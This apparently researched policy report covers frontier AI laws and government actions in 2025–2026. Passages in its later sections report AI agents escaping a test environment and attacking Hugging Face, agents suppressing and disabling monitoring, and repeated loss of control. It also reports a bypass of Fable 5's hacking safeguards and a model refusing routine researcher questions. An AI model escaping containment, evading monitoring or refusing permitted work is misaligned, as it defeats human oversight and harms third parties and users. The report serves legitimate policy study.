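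The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. This is the threshold Biden used, and it includes fine-tuning and other training after the main run. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must:

- publish a safety framework and follow it;
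- publish a report on each new frontier model no later than its release, with summaries of the risk assessments and of how far outsiders took part;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months;
- report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

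The framework has to address catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm counts only if the model contributes to it by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading human control.

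SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. A developer cannot punish them for reporting a serious danger to the authorities or to a manager. If an employee proves that a report contributed to the punishment, the company must show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

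The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that counts as large.

The act doesn't define an acceptable level of risk or require any particular safeguard. A company has to describe how it "approaches" danger thresholds, safeguards, outside testing and the security of its weights. It is then bound by that description, but it can change it. Suppose a framework promises two weeks of outside testing for every model. A company that releases a model after one week has broken the law, unless it first rewrites the framework to promise one week and publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

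SB 53 lets each company decide how much testing to promise. This weakens the complaint by the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, that the bill would make developers spend significant time and money preparing for hypothetical risks.

### What New York and Illinois add

New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill that would have let the state seek fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after the legislature agreed to amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026. The amendments aligned the act with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute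 Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version has lower fines, does not require third-party audits and has no whistleblower protections.

New York did keep a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. It also put a new office in its Department of Financial Services in charge of the law. Davis Polk adds that this office and the state's Attorney General will share enforcement. The office can write further rules, so it could make a general duty specific without another vote in the legislature, which SB 53 mostly does not allow.

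Illinois went further on audits. SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 and sets rules on the auditors' expertise and conflicts of interest, according to EIN Presswire's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
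| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audits | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Only California's law was in force during 2026, so the other two could have affected developers' conduct only by leading them to prepare. From January 2027, companies will probably report incidents to both states within New York's 72-hour deadline, because they would gain little by using the 15 days California allows.

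### The European duties

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, including American models offered in Europe. All developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them (including by attacking them), reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents to the European Commission.

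The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used 3.8 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold but below California's.

A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. A developer that signs its safety chapter commits to assessing four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. It must set a limit in advance on the risk it will accept, and go ahead with a model only if the risk stays within that limit. It must also send the Commission's AI Office a safety report by the time it releases the model and, in most cases, bring in outside evaluators. Unlike SB 53, the chapter makes release depend on the result of an assessment, although the developer still chooses the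 limit.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Act still applies to Meta, which has to show in some other way that it complies.

For the first year the Commission could not fine anyone under these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability in the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum fine for one violation.

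The Commission sent requests for information that same month. Companies can answer these without changing a model, much as developers could with Biden's survey. But the Commission can follow up with a fine or a withdrawal order, and Biden's Commerce Department had no comparable powers.

### What companies published

Most of the leading developers had safety frameworks before any law required one. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks. In SB 53, the California legislature found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough.

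The European code also drew on existing practice. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (2025), Stelling and colleagues compared the code's third draft with documents from more than a dozen companies. For most of the safety measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. These passages suggest that the industry had already considered most of what the code asked for, though they do not prove that the companies do what they describe.

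xAI is the best candidate for a company that changed because of the rules. It released a draft framework in February 2025 and missed its own deadline for finishing it that May. It signed the safety chapter at the end of July, the European duties began on 2 August, and later that month xAI published both a finished framework and the overdue model card for Grok 4. Critics had also been attacking xAI publicly over the missing documents, so the law may not have been the only cause. And the card came after the release, so it cannot have affected the decision to release Grok 4.

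SB 53 makes that kind of delay illegal for frontier models. A company also cannot skip the report by saying its model is not frontier, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1, because the law defines frontier models by training compute.

The rule still has a gap. A company "deploys" a model when it lets third parties use it, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google called the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, and a company that did the same could argue that its early users were evaluating the model.

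The duty to report on internal use is much newer. Earlier public commitments mostly concerned models a company was about to release, but a model can do damage while only its developer has access to it, as an OpenAI model did in July 2026. The state keeps the quarterly summaries confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether they have made any company more careful.

### Anthropic's framework before and after SB 53

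Anthropic adapted from an established framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. The May 2025 version set formal thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and for the automation of AI research. The company was still studying whether to add a threshold for cyberattacks. The policy also committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place.

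In December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a second document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. The framework covers cyberattacks, sabotage by the models and loss of control over them, as well as weapons. It also describes how the company protects its model weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic presented much of it as building on its existing practices, and kept the older policy as a voluntary one that could go beyond the law.

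On 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic revised its voluntary policy, adding regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals but dropping the commitment to pause. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

| | Before SB 53 | After SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | One voluntary policy | A compliance framework and a voluntary policy |
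| Cyberattacks | Under study, with no formal threshold | Part of the compliance framework |
| If safeguards are inadequate | Pause | Pause only with a significant lead over competitors |
| Risk reporting | Mostly with each new model | Also in regular risk reports |

Anthropic's documents became longer and covered more dangers, and the company clearly wrote its compliance framework because of SB 53. But it also weakened its most important promise about what it would do, and SB 53 did not prevent that. A developer can amend the framework the law requires if it explains why, and it can keep its most ambitious promises in a separate voluntary document. SB 53 still covers that document, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them.

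The change also shows how competition affects a company's promises without any government action. Anthropic tied its willingness to stop to its position against rivals, and in 2026 its closest rivals were American companies that SB 53 also covered. A law requiring all of them to pause under the same conditions would have dealt with that problem, but SB 53 does not require this.

### The first accusation under SB 53

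In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as having "high" hacking capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of violating SB 53. It argued that OpenAI's own framework required extra safeguards for such a model, in case the model acted against its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were only for models that could also work on their own for long periods.

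Before 2026, this would have been an argument about a broken promise, but SB 53 made it one about a possible violation of the law. That gives outsiders a reason to compare a framework with a release line by line. It also gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because a promise of "appropriate" testing is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to run a specific test.

### Incident reports and the attack on Hugging Face

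In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI may not have had to report the incident to California.

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two, theft of or tampering with a model's weights and loss of control of a model, count only if someone dies or is injured. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, which refers to the 50-person and $1 billion thresholds. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes this as a high bar but leaves out the fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

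The fourth kind could cover some of what happened in 2026. OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Before deciding whether to report, a company can argue about whether that amounted to deception and whether it raised the risk of a catastrophe enough to count. The European code is broader on this point. It lists serious cybersecurity breaches separately and gives signatories five days to report them, even if nobody is hurt.

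Nobody outside the state government and the companies knows how many reports developers have filed. SB 53 exempts the reports from public records requests, and the state's first summary of them, with anonymized totals, is not due before January 2027.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, had to use other powers to investigate. He served OpenAI with a subpoena on 1 October, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). His later court complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that the company answered his subpoenas mostly with blog posts and other public material, plus a few dozen redacted messages. If these allegations are accurate, the incident reports had not given the state complete information.

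### The lawsuit against OpenAI

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. It accuses OpenAI of removing safeguards from models during testing, missing signs in earlier weeks that agents had escaped, and breaking its internal policies while assuring the public that it tested models under strict control. OpenAI told CBS News that the suit singled it out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab" (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

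The choice of law matters because it determines what a court can order. SB 53 provides only for fines when a developer breaks its own framework. The unfair competition claim carries a smaller penalty of $2,500 per violation, according to Bonk's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), so 400 violations would equal one maximum SB 53 fine. But Bonta also wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Such an order could change how OpenAI trains and tests models, which no SB 53 fine would require.

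Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, went further and sought a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If a court granted it, Florida would have constrained training itself without having passed a law on frontier models.

OpenAI changed some of its conduct before either case could force it to. It isolated its test environments further, spent more on monitoring, and paused training after a later escape. The company attributes these steps to the incidents. Fear of liability may have contributed, but the timing does not show that the lawsuits caused the changes.

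OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047 in 2024, also asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the attack. It proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for signs that the models could break into other companies' systems, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports. OpenAI was already paying for this kind of monitoring by then, and a legal duty would make its competitors pay for it too.

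### California's attempt to go further

State officials also concluded that SB 53 was too weak. In September Newsom signed two laws to create a supply of independent auditors. SB 813 sets up a framework for organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a register of auditors (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Newsom also asked a panel of experts for ways to strengthen the rules on frontier models.

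The panel's recommendations, released on 18 November, would turn a disclosure law into one that controls developers' conduct. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists safety standards set by the state, independent testing during training and before release, and a power to order a model's emergency shutdown. The state could also cap "recursive self-improvement", in which AI models design their successors.

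CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical incidents, and that whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. State officials might also assign auditors to companies. A METR staff member had told the state senate that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the developers they want to keep working with.

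None of this was law by early December. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, would have to sign most of them.

### Codifying existing practice or preventing a retreat

Critics and some supporters of these laws agree that the laws mostly require what careful companies already did. SB 53 lets a developer meet the reporting duty with the system card it would have published anyway. On this view, the laws add paperwork at the leading companies and change little else.

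Supporters reply that developers can drop a voluntary practice when it becomes burdensome. OpenAI and Anthropic both loosened parts of their frameworks in spring 2025, before any of these laws applied. A legal duty should make such changes harder.

For SB 53, the evidence mostly favours the first view. After the law took effect, Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause, and the law gave California no way to enforce that commitment. SB 53 does protect disclosure. A large developer can no longer stop publishing a framework, release a frontier model without a report, or quietly ignore a promise in its framework. This minimum matters most for companies that published late or not at all, as xAI did in 2025.

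The European rules could do more to stop developers from weakening their safety frameworks, because the Commission can challenge a weak framework as well as punish a company for breaking one. By early December, it had held that power for only four months. Its first decision on a weakened framework, or on a release that went ahead despite a poor assessment, would be much better evidence of the rules' effect on developers' conduct than any document the companies have published so far.

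## February to June 2026: the Pentagon dispute and voluntary review before release

California and the European Union require developers to follow safety limits that the developers largely write themselves. In February 2026 the Pentagon instead demanded that Anthropic drop two of its limits on military use. By June the same administration was asking developers to let it test their most capable models before release.

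### What the Pentagon wanted

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's policy for the military was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

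Anthropic could not have blocked a use that these limits forbade, because once a model is running on the Pentagon's systems, the company cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued in emails that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. On that view, the clause could allow surveillance that Anthropic wanted to rule out. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

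The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which supported the government in court, argued that a company cannot embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the prohibitions.

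That would be a serious problem in the middle of an attack. But if the military knows about a prohibition in advance, it can use another supplier for that task, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many to choose from.

### The ultimatum and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

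Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this covered Amazon and Google, which sell services to the military and also supply much of the computing power Anthropic uses to train its models. It could have stopped Anthropic's training as well as its government sales.

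The formal designation of 3 March was narrower, excluding Anthropic from contracts involving national security systems. By then, civilian agencies including the Treasury and the State Department had begun ending their use of Claude. OpenAI had announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called that agreement's safeguards "safety theater".

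### Anthropic's pause pledge

On 24 February, the day of the meeting with Hegseth, Anthropic published the revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped its pause commitment. The company argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. It also said that some safeguards in its older policy were too demanding for one company to achieve alone, and that the political climate had turned against regulation.

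The evidence that the revision was a concession to the Pentagon is weak, despite the timing. The Pentagon wanted control over how it used finished models, whereas the pledge concerned when Anthropic would develop and release models. Two days after the revision, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms at great risk to its business.

Federal policy more plausibly affected the pledge by not holding Anthropic's rivals to a similar standard. A company that promises to pause alone gives up less if it expects the government to bind its rivals soon, and by 2026 Anthropic had no reason to expect that. This does not make the government responsible for the change, since Anthropic could have kept the pledge and accepted the disadvantage.

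### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to challenge him in two courts, as it explained in its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). It won one case and lost the other.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk the law covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
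| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| First ruling | 26 March: designation blocked for the time being | 8 April: designation left in place |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, two judges to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. By August the government had backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

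Judge Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for its criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair hearing. She relied heavily on officials' actions at the time. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here". In her view, officials who feared sabotage would not have kept negotiating. She also found that the law gave Hegseth no power to order defence contractors to stop all business with Anthropic.

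The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April, during the war with Iran, it declined to suspend the designation and described the harm to Anthropic as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to MeriTalk. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer argued at the May hearing that a department unhappy with a model could simply decline to buy it.

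In September, the majority held that the second law does not require malicious intent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the judges thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory update it. They attributed the designation to the failed contract talks and found "no causal connection" between it and the company's public statements. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the second law also required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

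The majority also relied on two incidents. According to Steptoe, Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic asserted that a potential military operation would violate its terms. Lin gives a milder account of what appear to be the same incidents. The refusals came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the other case, an Anthropic executive commented on the operation to a Pentagon contractor. The record does not show what the executive's concern was, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

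The two laws define risk differently, so the courts could reach different results on intent, but they also disagreed about the government's motive. The D.C. Circuit's explanation better accounts for what prompted the government's action, because Hegseth's deadline concerned a contract term. Lin's better accounts for the action's severity, because a customer that merely wanted different terms had no need to order thousands of other companies to stop doing business with the supplier. Under either explanation, the government used a national security label against an American developer that kept a limit on the use of its models.

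Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted that it would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). In the California case, a permanent injunction remained in force. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal, but National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* (2026) noted no further action there.

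### What the pressure changed

The surviving designation lets the Pentagon exclude Anthropic's products from its contracts but does not stop defence contractors from using Claude in their other business. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) advises that contractors have to remove the products only when a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing. The Pentagon had set itself a 30 September deadline to end its work with the company.

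The pressure did not make Anthropic remove the two prohibitions, so in that respect it failed as a constraint. It had more effect on which companies supplied the military. Anthropic had offered to drop most of its other restrictions during the talks, before Hegseth made any threat, so that offer looks more like ordinary bargaining with a large customer than a response to threats.

The dispute may have discouraged other developers from restricting how the government uses their models. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that in October, 17 former national security officials told the D.C. Circuit that no company can keep its safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. They also argued that excluding Anthropic would limit the government's access to advanced AI while it competes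 with China. Their first argument is plausible but hard to test, because a developer that leaves a restriction out of its next federal contract has no reason to announce it.

### Mythos Preview

The government was still fighting Anthropic in court when it sought access to the company's next model. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not release the model to the public because attackers could use it to break into systems. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to selected organisations that build or protect important software, so that they could find and repair the flaws first.

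Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before anyone outside the company could use Mythos, and later gave government partners access. According to news reports that Lin cites, the NSA and NASA started using the model in April, while the White House budget office prepared rules for other agencies to use it. On 17 April, seven weeks after Trump declared that the government would "not do business with" Anthropic again, Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together.

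Anthropic chose to brief officials and limit the release, though no federal rule required it to do either. It set up a staged release, with the government first, selected defenders next and the public later, if at all. The administration then designed a very similar process for the whole industry. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) linked the administration's plan to concern about models such as Mythos.

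### The May draft

Trump planned to sign an executive order on voluntary review before release in late May and invited technology executives to the ceremony. The draft asked developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

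Trump called off the signing at the last minute. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an overnight campaign against the draft by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, who reportedly dismissed it as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he did not want a "blocker" to get in the way of the American lead over China. He also told reporters "I didn’t like certain aspects of it" (SiliconANGLE, *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*, 2026).

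This is unusually direct, though not conclusive, evidence that framing AI as a race with China weakened a federal safety measure. Trump may have used China to justify a decision he made for the executives. Musk and Zuckerberg both run companies that would have had to wait for the reviews, so they had a commercial reason to object regardless of what China was doing.

The concern about the lead had some basis. If American models come out roughly four to eight months before comparable Chinese ones, a full 90-day delay would use up three-eighths to three-quarters of that lead, and a 30-day delay would use up an eighth to a quarter. Those are upper limits, because a developer can often run its own tests during the same weeks, and the draft was voluntary.

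### How Executive Order 14409 works

Trump signed the revised order on 2 June. It reduced the maximum access period to 30 days and added the Commerce Secretary to the officials consulted. Otherwise it kept most of the May draft.

The process starts with a classified benchmark of how well a model can hack. The NSA's director decides which models count as covered, and the government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate". Secret tests are harder to train for, and publishing them could reveal which attacks the government fears most. But a developer that disagrees with its model's designation may not see enough evidence to dispute it.

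A developer can ask whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can offer the government its 30 days of access before other trusted partners get theirs. The government must protect the developer's confidential information and intellectual property, and guard against hackers and its own insiders, because a government copy of an unreleased model would be another target for thieves.

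The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together, who get early access so they can strengthen critical infrastructure before the general release. The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities use such models where appropriate, and sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes.

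The order limits the government's access before the partners receive the model to 30 days, but it sets no limit on how long the partners' early access can last. Suppose Oxbow, the invented developer from earlier, finishes a covered model on 1 March and gives the government 30 days. Its partners get the model on 31 March and use it for two months, and the public gets it on 31 May. If Oxbow had planned to spend March on its own tests and release the model to everyone on 31 March, the government's 30 days caused no delay, but the partners' early access delayed the general release by two months.

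The order covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered. The order also sets no procedure for what happens if the tests reveal a serious danger. It gives officials no power to demand a repair or extend the 30 days, and its clause against mandatory licensing rules out treating the framework as an approval process. Some officials had earlier compared the planned system to the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether a drug can be sold, but under this order the developer decides whether to release a model.

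### A framework that the public cannot read

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline and briefed companies on 4 August. The order had called for designing it "with AI developers", but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details before the briefing, according to sources in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already taking place.

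The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and by early December there was no clear public sign that it had. OpenAI is the only developer known to have submitted a model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the company had given the government GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September. Developers do not have to disclose whether they take part, so there may be others.

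Officials have a good reason to keep the tests secret, since publishing them could reveal hacking techniques. They could still publish how a developer applies, how long a review usually takes and who sees the model. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and the right asked for publication, and that the preview largely left out open-source developers. A small company may therefore have to decide whether to join before it can read the terms, while its largest competitors have already heard them from officials.

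### How voluntary the scheme is

Critics attacked the order from opposite sides. Lennett quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, who said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans" because it was voluntary. Lennett also quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who called its voluntary status a "continuing fiction". Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026) took a middle position, advising companies that taking part might become an industry norm.

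Sanders is right about the text, since a developer that refuses breaks no law. Thierer's objection concerns the government's other powers, and by June developers had good reason to take those powers seriously. Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing a contract term, and later in June the Commerce Department used export law against its models. In September, the D.C. Circuit strengthened the threat by ruling that a developer can be a supply-chain risk without intending any harm. The court based this partly on the developer having trained the model, which is true of every developer.

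The threat of losing federal contracts matters more to some companies than to others. OpenAI and Google sell to federal agencies, and Musk's SpaceX, which now includes his AI company, has large federal launch contracts. All three could lose far more from a hostile administration than from a 30-day review. The threat is weaker for Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising, though it still needs the government's goodwill on matters such as competition law.

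Developers also have some power over the government. Anthropic refused the Pentagon in February, but by April officials were discussing how to use Mythos because they wanted its capabilities. Executives reportedly got the May signing cancelled overnight. A company with one of the best models can probably bargain over how long officials have to review it and which partners get access next, but refusing the review altogether would be harder.

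The leading developers may not have wanted to refuse. OpenAI and Anthropic had given the government unreleased models since 2024, before it could make any comparable threat, and Anthropic had itself arranged the staged release of Mythos. The framework mostly organised what these two already did. The clearest evidence of pressure would be a developer that joined despite wanting to stay out, or one that stayed out and then lost a contract or a licence. Either could have happened without becoming public, given the secrecy around the framework.

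## The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models and the staged release of GPT-5.6

The executive order of 2 June left every release decision to the developer. Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export law to cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models, and the company switched them off for everyone. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request. These are the clearest cases since 2024 of federal officials changing when the public could use a frontier model.

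### From launch to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing. It offered Fable 5 to the general public, with safeguards meant to block access to the model's hacking abilities. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI and private testers had helped to attack those safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch, and none had found a universal jailbreak.

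Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards against hacking, and senior officials heard about it. David Sacks, who had opposed the May draft of the review order, said on the administration's behalf that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that partly supports this account, saying that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Anthropic called the affair a misunderstanding and said that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

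Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June and took effect immediately. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States.

The order did not prohibit Americans from using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A billing address in Boston does not show whether a customer is a citizen, a permanent resident (whom the order did not cover) or a foreign student (whom it did). A mistake could bring criminal or civil penalties, and applying for licences for millions of foreign users was impractical. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for all customers within hours and left its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, running.

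*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) suggests that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose. The shutdown did make American customers feel the effects of an order aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic's practical reasons were enough to explain the decision.

### The dispute over the danger

Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models. His letter didn't explain how an intelligence agency might use them, but the concern was probably that one could open a Fable 5 account and get Mythos 5's hacking abilities if the safeguards failed. Anthropic considered Mythos 5 better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Only the safeguards kept Fable 5's users from those abilities, and a small hole in the safeguards could lead to larger ones.

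Officials may have had a further reason. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. The report relied on a single source, and Anthropic said nobody in government had raised the matter with the company.

Anthropic replied that Amazon's finding gave attackers nothing new. The company had set its safety classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and it argued that the researchers had got only requests of this kind past them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report.

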